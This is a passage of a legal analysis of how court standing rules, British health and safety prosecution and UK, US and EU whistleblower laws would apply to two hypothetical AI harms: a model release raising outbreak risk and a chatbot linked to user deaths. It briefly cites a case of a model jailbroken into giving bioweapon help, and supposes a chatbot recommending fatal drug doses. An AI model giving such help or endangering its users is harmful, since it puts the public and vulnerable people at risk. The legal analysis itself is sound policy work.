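Two Swiss cases about nuclear power show how this approach applies to a rare disaster. In *Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland* (1997), people who lived near the Mühleberg power station wanted a court to review its new operating licence. The Strasbourg judges held, by twelve votes to eight, that the right to a court under Article 6 did not apply, because the residents had not shown that the station exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. One dissenter asked whether the local population had to be irradiated before it could go to court. Neighbours of the Beznau station lost for the same reason in *Athanassoglou v Switzerland* (2000). The majority thought their real objection was to nuclear power in general, which was a matter for democratic decision. Because both cases concerned the right to a court, the judges did not decide whether a reactor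 could violate the right to life. The residents in these cases at least lived closer to the danger than other people did, which is true of nobody in the release example.

Climate change led the European Court of Human Rights to relax its rules for associations. *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) arose from a complaint by four elderly women and an association of older women, who are more likely than most people to die in a heatwave. The four women's individual claims failed because a person bringing a climate case must show especially intense exposure to the effects and a pressing need for individual protection, a threshold the court deliberately set high. The court accepted the association's claim because the association existed to defend people against climate change and could properly represent them. According to the court's press release, *Violations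 of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), the judges found a violation of Article 8 by sixteen votes to one. In August 2024, Switzerland's government objected to the wider standing for associations, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*.

An association worried about AI is unlikely to be able to use the same route, given the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal gangs, businesses and residents had dumped, buried and burned waste around Naples and Caserta. About 2.9 million people lived in the 90 municipalities that the Italian government listed as affected. Five associations joined the case, and the court rejected all their claims. It said it had let the Swiss association sue because of special features of climate change, such as the need to share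 burdens between generations. Since the court did not extend that exception to toxic waste, it may well refuse to extend it to AI, although a campaigner could argue that a catastrophe caused by AI has those features too.

The individual residents were more successful. Italy argued that they had to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness, but the judges disagreed. The residents only needed to have lived for a long time in places the state itself had listed, and to have faced a risk that was "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable". Scientific uncertainty about the effect on each person did not remove the state's duty, partly because the duty included investigating that effect. Otherwise a government could avoid its obligations by failing to investigate. According to FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025), this was the first time the court had found a violation of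 the right to life in an environmental pollution case.

This is probably the best human rights precedent for the chatbot example. The risk already exists, it is spread over millions of people, and nobody can say whom it will kill. The company's list of account holders could serve the same purpose as the list of municipalities. But Italy's authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s and about rising cancer rates since 1996. A government that had only just learned of a one-in-a-million risk would have a much better defence.

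The court also relied on the official list to reject the claims of nine applicants. They, or the relatives they sued for, had not lived in a listed municipality, although some of those places were surrounded by listed ones. The court said it did not have enough evidence that the pollution had reached them. Judges who require that much evidence about pollution from a neighbouring town are unlikely to accept that a possible future outbreak threatens one particular claimant. The risk must also be "imminent", which the European Court of Human Rights interprets as close to the claimant in both place and time.

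### Why a prosecutor does not need to be a victim

These limits on who may sue do not apply to a state that enforces its own law. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v Stevens* (2000), the US Supreme Court described a breach of the law as an injury to the government's sovereignty, which is enough for it to bring a criminal case. OSHA likewise does not have to show that a hazard has hurt the agency, or that any particular employee is likely to die. The majority in *TransUnion* gave a political reason for the difference: the public can hold the government, but not a private claimant, to account for how it enforces the law.

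British law separates the duty from the private claim even more clearly, because under section 47 of the 1974 Act a breach of the general duties does not give anyone a right to sue for damages. In England and Wales, section 38 generally allows only an inspector, or someone with the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, to prosecute. HSE could therefore prosecute the chatbot's developer for exposing its British users to a material risk, even though section 3 gives a bereaved family no claim.

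The weakness is that the regulator may do nothing. American courts presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Heckler v Chaney* (1985), when death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used for lethal injections. English courts are more open to such challenges. Someone seeking judicial review needs only a "sufficient interest", and campaign groups often qualify, though claimants who rely on Convention rights must meet the Strasbourg test for victims. If HSE refused to investigate an AI developer because it wrongly believed that section 3 cannot apply to software, a court could tell it to reconsider, but would be very unlikely to order a prosecution.

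## British protection for workers who disclose a danger

HSE can act only on dangers it hears about, and the *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects British workers who report them. Parliament added the main provisions through the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, after several disasters in which staff had warned of danger beforehand. Before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, for instance, managers had dismissed captains' requests for a light to show whether the bow doors were open.

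An employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise mistreat a worker for making a protected disclosure. The protection starts on the first day of the job, and compensation for dismissal has no upper limit.

A disclosure qualifies under section 43B if the worker gives information and reasonably believes both that disclosing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of the listed matters. Those most relevant to AI are a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, danger to "the health or safety of any individual", damage to the environment, and deliberate concealment of any of these. The matter can be past, present or future, but a future one must be "likely".

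### Facts and the public interest

A bare accusation may not count as information. Blake's *Whistleblowing*, a paper for employment lawyers, quotes an example from *Geduld* (2010), a decision of the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT). Telling a hospital that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks gives it information, whereas telling it that it is breaking health and safety rules only makes an allegation. The EAT later warned in *Kilraine* (2016) that the two are often intertwined, and the Court of Appeal held in the same case that the words need enough factual content to be capable of showing a listed matter.

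An engineer who wrote only that "this model is reckless" might have no protection. She would have a much stronger claim to protection if she wrote that the model had helped six out of ten novices complete a step they had failed without it, and that the company had switched off the filter meant to prevent this.

Parliament added the public interest requirement in 2013 because workers had been able to treat complaints about their own contracts as whistleblowing. The Court of Appeal considered the requirement in *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017). Nurmohamed, an estate agent, had told his managers that the company was misstating £2 million to £3 million of costs, which reduced the commission of more than 100 senior managers, including him. The court held that the employment tribunal was entitled to find that he reasonably believed his disclosures were in the public interest.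 It looked at how many people the wrongdoing affected, which interests it affected and how badly, the kind of wrongdoing, and who was responsible.

A risk of death to members of the public should easily meet this test in both the release example and the chatbot example. The worker keeps her protection even if she makes the disclosure in bad faith, for example because she dislikes her manager, but a tribunal can then reduce her compensation by up to 25%.

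### How likely is "likely"?

The main decision on the word "likely" is *Kraus v Penna Plc and Another* (2003). Kraus, a human resources consultant, told a client's director that planned redundancies could breach employment law. The client soon stopped using his services, and he claimed that his warning was the reason. The Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) upheld the decision to strike out his claim. Edwards reports in *Public interest disclosures* that the EAT held that "likely" requires more than a possibility or risk that the employer might break the law. According to Casemine's *Kraus v. Penna Plc & Anor*, the EAT relied on an earlier case that took the word to mean "probable" or "more probable than not".

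The EAT also held that a worker could not rely on a legal obligation that did not exist, even if he reasonably believed it did. The Court of Appeal overruled that part of *Kraus* in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Personnel Today's *Whistleblower's 'reasonable belief' is sufficient* (2007) explains that Babula, a college lecturer, went to the police about his predecessor's remarks to students after the college ignored him. He thought the remarks amounted to criminal incitement to religious hatred. No such offence existed at the time, but his disclosure still qualified because his mistake was reasonable. Barnett's *Whistleblowing Kraus v Penna* (2007) described *Kraus* as "frequently criticised", but the criticism that succeeded in *Babula* did not concern the word "likely".

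Tribunals still tend to read "likely" as "probably". In *O Argence-Lafon v Ark Syndicate Management Limited* (2025), an underwriter suspected that an oil company had made a fraudulent insurance claim over a well in Vietnam. The employment tribunal asked whether he reasonably believed his information tended to show that the claim was "probably" fraudulent, and the EAT found no legal error in its analysis. Both that case and *Kraus* were about breaches of the law, and no appeal court appears to have settled what "likely" means for dangers to health.

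There are some grounds for a lower standard. In *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), the House of Lords held that "likely" in disability discrimination law means "could well happen". English judges read the word similarly in environmental assessment. A court could reasonably say that Parliament did not want workers to keep quiet until a disaster was more probable than not.

But a lower standard would not help much in the release example, because nobody would naturally say that a 1 in 10,000 event "could well happen". The result depends more on what has to be likely than on how likely it has to be.

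### Likely injury or likely exposure

The Act refers to information that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". An employer would argue that an injury must be likely, while a worker would argue that exposure to danger is enough and may already have begun. The table applies both readings to the two examples, taking "likely" to mean more probable than not, as in *Kraus*.

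| What must be likely | Release example | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular person in a year | No: 1 in 1 billion | No: 1 in 1 million |
| Death of at least one person in a year | No: 1 in 10,000 | Yes: practically certain |
| Exposure of people to a risk of death | Yes, once the company releases the model | Yes, in ordinary use |

The wording favours the worker. Parliament wrote "endangered" for people, but the next item on the list is that the environment "has been, is being or is likely to be damaged". If Parliament had wanted to require a likely injury, it could have written "injured". American courts drew much the same distinction in the air pollution cases, where "endanger" required less proof than "adverse effect". The phrase "is being endangered" also omits "likely". Once the model is public, a worker can therefore say that it is endangering people now, and the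 definition of "likely" in *Kraus* no longer matters.

Before the release, the relevant probability is that the model will be released. If the board has set a date for next month, people will more likely than not be exposed. If the board is still deciding and the chance of release is only 30%, the worker may have no protection under *Kraus*, even though her warning would be most useful then. She could argue that the model is already a danger because somebody might steal it, much as the Science Museum's cooling towers were a danger before anyone had caught legionnaires' disease.

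The employer's best reply is that almost every business exposes somebody to a one-in-a-billion risk, so "endangered" must mean more than that. A court would probably agree that some minimum applies. It might borrow the material risk test from section 3, although no court has settled how that test would apply to the release example.

The employer could also argue that a model endangers nobody until a criminal has used it to make a pathogen, which brings the probability back to 1 in 10,000. That does not fit the ordinary meaning of "endanger" very well, since someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground endangers the children before any of them picks it up.

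That argument does not apply to environmental damage, which must itself be likely if it has not already happened. A worker who disclosed a 1 in 10,000 chance of ecological disaster would have to rely on a different item on the list. A disclosure that a British data centre was running turbines without a permit would be much simpler, because this would breach a legal obligation regardless of the turbines' effect on the air.

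### Must anyone know who the individual is?

HSE's *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers* says that "any individual" includes customers, patients, consumers and members of the public. This is only guidance, but tribunals seem to take the same approach.

In *Declan Durey v South Central Ambulance Service NHS Foundation Trust* (2024), a student paramedic objected to a change in training. Students would spend at least 225 hours as an extra member of an ambulance crew, down from 750, and work the remaining hours under supervision. He feared that they would qualify without enough training and put patients at risk. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the finding that his belief was unreasonable. But nobody seems to have objected that he couldn't name a patient at risk, and he could hardly have done so, because the danger was to future patients of paramedics who had not yet qualified.

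The EAT had also interpreted a related rule broadly. That rule covers employees who take steps to protect "other persons" from danger. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken that he thought unfit to eat. The EAT held that "other persons" could include members of the public, not just the chef's colleagues.

These decisions do not settle the position in the chatbot example, because the danger to each user is so small. The employer could go through the list of 100 million account holders and say of each one, accurately, that his risk is only one in a million. The worker could reply that about a hundred people die every year and that each of them is an individual, although nobody knows which. (If a doctor says that somebody on a train has measles, she is talking about an individual even if she cannot say who it is.)

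The worker has the better argument here. Section 43B does not require her to name anyone at risk, and the company probably holds data showing which users are most vulnerable. Her argument is weaker in the release example because almost certainly nobody will be hurt in any given year, so she would have to persuade the tribunal that exposure to the risk is enough.

The danger can arise in the United Kingdom or elsewhere, so the worker can rely on the risk to all 100 million users, whereas a prosecution under section 3 might be limited to the risk to British users. But HSE says that the worker must ordinarily work in Great Britain. An engineer in California has no protection under the Act, even if the model endangers only British people.

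### What a worker may reasonably believe

A tribunal first asks what the worker believed when she made the disclosure, and then whether that belief was reasonable. She does not have to prove that the danger is real. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board*, a case about an obstetrician, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the test of reasonableness is objective but takes account of the worker's own circumstances. A researcher who tested a model would therefore have to take the results into account, while a security guard who overheard researchers discussing them could reasonably be more alarmed because he would know less.

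Tribunals sometimes fail to ask what the worker believed and whether that belief was reasonable. In *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026), an accountant told her employer that a man who had been reviewing her work was disqualified from being a company director. The tribunal rejected her whistleblowing claims because it thought she was pursuing a private dispute and because she had not shown that anyone had committed an offence. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the tribunal had made no finding about what she believed, and had relied on its own view instead of assessing whether her belief was reasonable from her position. It sent part of her case to a new tribunal.

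She still lost her dismissal claim, because the tribunal had found that she was dismissed mainly for her mistakes and her poor relationship with the man. The rule for lesser mistreatment is more generous to workers, since the disclosure need only have had more than a trivial influence on the employer. An AI researcher who has already quarrelled with her managers over safety could easily have the same difficulty proving why they dismissed her.

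The requirement of reasonable belief helps workers most when experts disagree. Lord Justice Underhill said in *Chesterton* that more than one view may be reasonable, and that a tribunal should not impose its own. If credible experts give very different estimates of the chance of an outbreak, the worker may be able to rely on the higher one without proving that it is correct. The information also needs only to *tend* to show the danger. In *Durey*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal said this can make a real difference, because evidence may support a conclusion that it would be unreasonable to treat as certain.

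If the law required an injury to be more likely than not, a careful researcher who calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outbreak would have no protection on this ground, because she would not believe that an injury was likely. A colleague who reasonably misread the same test results and put the chance at 60% would be protected. Parliament is very unlikely to have meant to reward the less accurate of the two, which is a further reason to think that exposure to danger is enough.

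A belief can also stop being reasonable. Argence-Lafon's first three disclosures were protected. Then the loss adjusters answered his questions in detail, and a second firm, whose reviewer was a drilling expert, also thought the insured event had probably happened. He said he was still convinced the claim was invalid, but the tribunal did not accept that his last two disclosures were protected, because things had "moved on considerably". Similarly, Durey failed because he had no reasonable basis for rejecting the ambulance trust's explanation.

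This gives an AI developer some influence over what its staff may reasonably believe. It could commission an outside review of a model, choose the reviewer and decide what the reviewer sees. A worker who repeated her warning afterwards would need a reason to doubt the review. Knowing that the company had withheld the worst test results, for example, would be a very good reason.

### Reporting a breach of the law instead

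A worker who is unsure whether the danger is great enough can instead report that the company is breaking the law. If releasing a model exposes the public to a material risk, the company may be breaching section 3 of the 1974 Act. Such a breach is both a criminal offence and a failure to comply with a legal obligation, and disclosing either can qualify for protection. She would not have to show that an injury was likely, because a breach of section 3 does not require an injury.

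It is unclear whether section 3 covers the wider dangers of frontier AI, but under *Babula* this matters less to a worker than to a prosecutor, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the duty exists. Section 3 is broadly worded, and no court appears to have rejected that reading. Section 43B could therefore protect her for reporting a breach even if a court later held that the duty had never applied to her employer.

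A worker should still say roughly which law she has in mind. In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2017), which Blake discusses, an employee complained that her managing director had used her computer to deal with an outside trader without telling the trader that he was not her. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that believing certain actions are wrong is not enough, because they might be immoral or undesirable without breaching a legal obligation. The original tribunal should have identified the source of the obligation, though not in detail. An AI worker who complained only that her employer had broken a voluntary safety commitment would have the same problem.

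### Serious and imminent danger

Sections 44 and 100 of the 1996 Act contain separate health and safety protections, which cover people who act on a danger as well as those who report one. Section 100 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for leaving work, or for taking appropriate steps to protect herself or others, when faced with a danger she reasonably believed to be "serious and imminent". Section 44 forbids lesser punishments for the same conduct.

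In *Oudahar v Esporta Group Ltd* (2011), a chef at a health club refused to mop behind some fryers because maintenance work had left electric wires hanging out of the wall. His employer believed the maintenance manager, who said the area was safe, and dismissed him. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the employer's disagreement was irrelevant. Otherwise, an employer could defeat the protection just by disagreeing. A tribunal must decide whether the employee reasonably believed in the danger and acted appropriately, and then whether that conduct was the main reason for the dismissal.

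The employee must still reasonably believe that the danger is serious and imminent, which is a much higher threshold than in section 43B. In *Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting Limited* (2022), a laser cutter texted his manager early in the first Covid lockdown that he would stay away from work because of the risk of infection. His employer dismissed him about a month later. TLT's *Danger all around Court of Appeal on risks at work* mentions that he had worked in a pub in the meantime. He lost in the employment tribunal, the EAT and the Court of Appeal because the tribunal had found that he did not reasonably believe there was a serious and imminent danger at his workplace. However, the Court of Appeal accepted that a danger at work can count even if people also face it elsewhere, which is more generous than how the US Supreme Court treated Covid in *NFIB*.

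Some workers won Covid cases. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding that one woman's dismissal was automatically unfair. Her employer had wanted her to come to his home when government guidance did not make it necessary.

Bourne-Arton suggests in *Can an employee refuse to come to work for fear of contracting* that "imminent" probably means likely to happen very soon. An outbreak with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year is not imminent in that sense. The chatbot causes about two deaths a week, so its danger is arguably imminent for its users as a group. But if an engineer shut the product down without permission, a tribunal would have to decide whether that was an appropriate step. The employer would also have a defence if her action was so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed her for it.

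Another part of section 100 may be more useful. It protects an employee who tells her employer, by reasonable means, about circumstances connected with her work that she reasonably believes are "harmful or potentially harmful to health or safety". In *Darrell Miles v Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency*, another Covid case, the EAT confirmed that this threshold is lower than "serious and imminent danger". According to Thompsons' *Serious and imminent danger*, the tribunal found that Miles reasonably believed his working conditions were harmful, but not that they put him in serious and imminent danger.

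The ordinary meaning of "potentially harmful" covers the release example, without any need to show that harm is likely. This part of the section does not specify whose health must be at risk, so it may include the public's. However, it covers only reports to the employer, and only where the workplace has no safety representative or safety committee, or where it was not reasonably practicable to raise the matter through them.

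### Whom a worker can tell

A disclosure that qualifies under section 43B is protected only if the worker makes it to the right person. Telling her employer is easiest, because the Act imposes no further conditions. She can also tell a lawyer while getting legal advice.

A worker can go directly to a *prescribed person*, usually a regulator that ministers have listed for particular subjects, without first telling her employer. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject is within that regulator's remit. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive and local councils as enforcers of health and safety law, and the Information Commissioner for data protection. Since 2014 it has also included Members of the House of Commons, for any subject assigned to another listed body.

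No listed body appears to deal specifically with frontier AI, and the AI Security Institute does not appear to be listed. A worker could tell HSE about a dangerous model and argue that section 3 made it reasonable to think HSE was responsible. Her employer would point out that HSE gives low priority to consumer products and has never claimed to regulate a model's wider risks to the public. The worker probably has the better case, particularly for an outbreak that endangers people who have never used the product, but she would be taking a risk.

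If a worker goes to a newspaper, the police or the AI Security Institute, the conditions are stricter. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of several other conditions, the most practical being that she has already told her employer or a prescribed person. Otherwise she must reasonably believe that her employer would punish her for telling either of them or, where there is no prescribed person, that her employer would probably conceal or destroy the evidence if she told it.

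These further conditions do not apply if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". A danger to a thousand lives sounds exceptionally serious, but the Act does not specify how a tribunal should treat a very serious outcome that is also very improbable. The worker's reasonable belief that the failure is exceptionally serious may not be enough, because the Act requires that it is and makes no exception for reasonable belief.

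A developer could remove some of this uncertainty by authorising staff, in its whistleblowing procedure, to contact the AI Security Institute. The law would then treat a disclosure to the institute as one made to the employer, and the stricter conditions would not apply.

### Contracts, contractors and reform

Section 43J partly addresses the complaints the Commons committee heard about restrictive contracts. It voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. But she must decide whether her disclosure is protected before she makes it. If she is wrong about the meaning of "likely", or about whether HSE was the right body, the confidentiality clause may still bind her. She also loses the protection of section 43B if making the disclosure is a crime, for instance under the Official Secrets Act.

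The Act covers some people who are not the developer's employees. In *McTigue* (2016), the EAT held that an agency worker can bring a whistleblowing claim against the organisation where she works if it had a substantial part in setting her terms, even if the agency is also her employer. A contractor who tests models through an agency may therefore be protected. HSE says that volunteers and people who are genuinely self-employed generally are not, which would exclude some independent researchers who look for dangerous capabilities in their own time.

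The latest change to section 43B concerns sexual harassment, not AI. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added it to the list of matters a worker can disclose, according to the *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*. Weightmans' *Employment Rights Act series sexual harassment reports protected disclosures* (2026) confirms that this took effect on 6 April 2026. Baroness Kramer's broader 2022 bill in the House of Lords would have replaced the 1998 Act and created an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but it did not become law.

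Ministers could improve protection for AI whistleblowers without a new Act of Parliament. They can add the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons by order, and could extend the definition of "worker" to independent researchers by another order. Parliament would have to amend section 43B to change the word "likely".

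## American and European protection for people who disclose a danger

In Britain, a worker can report a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health under section 43B. American and EU laws are often narrower. Some protect her only if she suspects her employer is breaking the law, while others also protect reports of dangers that no law forbids. Few laws restrict the release of a frontier model, so an AI researcher may well be worried about something legal.

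The United States has no general federal statute protecting whistleblowers at private companies, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. These whistleblowers depend on state laws, federal statutes about particular industries or subjects, and court decisions that bar employers from firing people for reasons contrary to public policy. Those decisions vary between states, and an employee can seldom know in advance whether a court will apply them to her.

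### California's requirement of a breach

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the institute considers section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing law for their staff. It forbids retaliation against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a statute or regulation. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026), she can tell a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation, and her employer may not adopt a rule that prevents this. She does not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

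The institute describes a case in which safety testers find that a model, after a little *jailbreaking* (prompting that gets around its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. Section 1102.5 protects a tester who warns the government only if the company has violated a law or regulation. This case is very close to the release example, and a higher probability of an outbreak would help the tester only if it made the release unlawful.

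She would therefore have to find a law that the release might break, and neither the general duty clause nor California's law on concealed dangers is likely to cover it. She might have a stronger complaint if the company had told customers that it tested every model for biological misuse but had skipped the tests. That statement might breach consumer protection law, and section 1102.5 would protect a report about it. But if the company had made no such claim, it could release the same model and she would have no false statement to report.

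California protects some reports of danger even where no law is broken. The *Whistleblower Protection Act* notice for staff at California State University, Dominguez Hills also covers reports of unsafe working conditions and practices, but only "with reference to employee safety or health". California's SB 53 has since given some AI staff a separate right to report catastrophic risks.

### Retaliation claims under safety and environmental statutes

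Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees from retaliation for complaining about safety at work, either to OSHA or to their employer. However, OSHA's regulations exclude complaints that concern only the safety of the general public. The section would therefore protect a biologist who complained that a developer's laboratory lacked the equipment to handle a pathogen, but not one who complained only that the finished model might help a terrorist obtain that pathogen. The remedy is also weak, because an employee has only 30 days to complain to OSHA about retaliation, and only the government can then take the employer to court.

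Several environmental statutes have their own sections prohibiting retaliation. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Brief for the Assistant Secretary for Occupational Safety and Health* lists those in the federal laws on water pollution, solid waste and clean air. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Knox v. United States Department of Interior* (2002), the claimant relied on the Clean Air Act's section and a similar one in the Toxic Substances Control Act.

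These sections would protect a worker at Southaven who reported that xAI's turbines lacked permits, but not one who reported what the model trained with that electricity could do. Each section protects people who help enforce its own statute, and none of these statutes covers AI models.

### The EU's list of subjects

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) protects contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report straight to a public authority without telling the company first. If the company then punishes them, it has to prove that it had a reason other than the report.

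The directive is more restrictive about what they can report. It protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, which include product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food safety, public health, consumer protection, and the security of personal data and computer networks. These fields can be narrower than their names suggest, because they refer to particular EU laws. "Public health" here means rules on organs and other substances of human origin, medicines and medical devices, patients' rights, and tobacco, and does not extend to outbreaks in general.

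A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without strictly violating them. This would help an employee whose company had found a loophole, but the conduct must still defeat the purpose of an existing rule. A future breach must be "very likely". This requirement applies to the breach, not the harm, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outbreak would not disqualify a report if the release would certainly be unlawful.

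The chatbot example fits the list better than the release example. EU law requires consumer products to be safe, so an employee could reasonably argue that a chatbot that kills a hundred people a year is an unsafe product, although her employer might reply that the product rules do not cover an online service. The release does not fit any listed field well. A report that thieves could easily copy the model's weights might fall under network security, but a report about what the model can do would not. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has now extended the directive to breaches of that Act.

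EU countries can protect more kinds of disclosure than the directive requires. French law also covers good-faith reports of a threat to the general interest, even if no one has broken a rule. An engineer at a Paris developer such as Mistral may therefore have protection that the directive alone would not give her.

### New York's law on danger

New York made a similar change to its law in 2022. The deleted words in LegiScan's *NY A05144* show that Section 740 of the state's Labor Law had protected an employee who reported a danger to the public only if a violation of the law had created it. The section now protects an employee who reports either a violation or an activity that she reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It could therefore protect a tester in New York who reports a model that she reasonably believes poses such a danger,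 even if the model is lawful.

The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2022) gives the full text of the statute. Section 740 covers former employees and individual contractors, which could include freelancers who test models. It protects employees who object to a dangerous activity, refuse to take part in it, or report it to a supervisor or almost any American public body, including Congress, a court or a regulator. That body's remit does not have to include AI, so employees avoid the uncertainty that British workers face over whether HSE is the right regulator. Reports to a newspaper or the UK's AI Security Institute are not covered, because neither is a public body under the statute.

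Before going to a public body, she must make a good faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She need not do this if there "is an imminent and serious danger" to the public. Unlike some of the other exceptions, this one does not refer to her reasonable belief, so she may lose her protection if she reasonably thinks a danger is imminent and a court later disagrees. She could more safely rely on the exception for an employee who reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. For the chatbot, the exception for practices that could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare may also help.

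If the employer retaliates, the whistleblower has two years to sue and is entitled to a jury trial. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the violation was wilful, malicious or wanton.

A few other laws protect people who report danger. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, cite an Illinois law under which an employee needs only a "good faith belief" that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger. They also cite a federal statute that protects railway workers who in good faith report a "hazardous safety or security condition", so these workers have clearer protection than researchers who test frontier models in California.

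### The Park Police chief

New York and Illinois use almost the same words as the *Whistleblower Protection Act*, the federal law for civil servants. That Act does not cover an AI company's employees, though it could cover a federal official who tests a company's models. It matters here mainly because federal judges have spent decades deciding what counts as a "substantial and specific danger". State courts need not follow those decisions, but may well look to them.

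The leading case arose from an interview that Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, gave to the *Washington Post* in November 2003. The White House budget office had decided not to seek more money for her force, and she told the reporter that she had too few officers to protect the public. Her supervisor put her on leave three days after the article appeared, and the Department of the Interior dismissed her in July 2004.

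The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals, first ruled against Chambers because reasonable people could disagree about police budgets. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that this was the wrong test. An employee can disclose a danger created by a policy that reasonable people support. Under the Federal Circuit's test, an AI company could not defeat a claim just by showing that its decision to release a model was a reasonable business judgement.

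The Federal Circuit has identified three factors that help decide whether a danger is substantial and specific: how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur, and how bad the consequences would be. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), it applied them to Chambers's remark that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court found the remark protected. It reasoned that traffic accidents are serious, that she had identified a cause, and that the harm was certain because it had already happened. Her expertise in public safety also made her belief more reasonable.

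The judges did not decide whether the law protected Chambers's vaguer remark that there were not enough officers to protect Washington's green spaces. They held that it did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for another $8 million, because a budget figure is not a danger. In January 2011, more than seven years after the interview, the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the department to cancel her dismissal in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*.

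### Dangers that were too vague

A report to Congress on the 1978 law that first protected federal whistleblowers said it would cover a nuclear engineer who said that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an official who complained that EPA was not doing enough for the environment. The Merit Systems Protection Board later said more generally that disclosing a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing is not protected.

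In the Federal Circuit's *Herman v. Dep't of Justice* (1999), a psychologist at a Florida prison camp had warned that the camp had only an informal agreement to use a nearby hospital's room for suicidal inmates. He lost because the room was available and he had not criticised it. He feared only that somebody might "drop the ball". *MSPB upholds former Park Police chief's removal* mentions a similar decision from 2005 about a claim that poor prison security endangered the public.

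In *Valenzuela v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a customs employee who had reported that a defective alert system "could be harmful to national security and public safety". He had not explained what harm would follow, and by his own account the alarm reset itself. An AI researcher who wrote only that a model "could be harmful to public safety" would probably lose for the same reason.

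A danger can also fail this test even when it plainly affects many people. Ruth Etzel directed EPA's Office of Children's Health Protection and promoted a draft federal strategy on lead. In her *Complaint* (2021), she claimed to have disclosed a substantial and specific danger from childhood lead poisoning. In *Etzel v. EPA* (2024), the Federal Circuit upheld the Board's finding that she had made no protected disclosure. Rodriguez (2024), in *EPA Doctor Not A Whistleblower For Slamming Lead Plan*, reports that she had criticised the agency's plan to reduce lead in drinking water as inadequate. The case suggests that a well-known harm to a large population, such as lead's harm to children, is not enough by itself. The employee probably also has to show how a particular decision or defect adds to it.

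### The three factors in the two examples

The table compares the Park Police case with the release and the chatbot.

| Factor | Parkway patrols | Release example | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Accidents had already increased | 1 in 10,000 a year | Practically certain |
| Timing | Already happening | 1 in 1,000 within ten years | A death about every four days |
| Consequences | Traffic accidents | 1,000 deaths | 100 deaths a year |

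The chatbot satisfies all three factors, and the parkway case is a good precedent for a danger whose victims nobody can identify. Chambers could cite an increase in accidents, although she did not name any driver who had crashed because two officers were missing, and some of the accidents would have happened anyway. Deaths caused by the chatbot would not show up in ordinary mortality figures, so an employee would need different evidence. Test results showing that the chatbot recommended fatal drug doses would be specific evidence, as would the company's own data on users in crisis.

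Federal judges ask whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that the employee knew, or could easily find out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. She would therefore not have to prove that the chatbot had killed anyone.

The release example is much weaker on likelihood and timing. An employee could point to a particular model and describe exactly how it might help a criminal, but the outbreak has no expected date and almost certainly will not happen during her career. Even if she reasonably accepted the more pessimistic expert's estimate from the first section, the chance would be only 1 in 100 a year.

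### Whether severity can make up for low probability

Under the Federal Circuit's 2008 reasoning, a very grave harm cannot easily compensate for a low probability. The court treated likelihood and timing as relevant to whether a danger is *specific*, and consequences as relevant to whether it is *substantial*, and the Act requires both. On this reading, a thousand deaths would make a danger substantial but no more specific. In *Ethyl*, by contrast, severity could make up for a low probability. The Federal Circuit also said that disclosing a danger should not be protected if the danger could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions".

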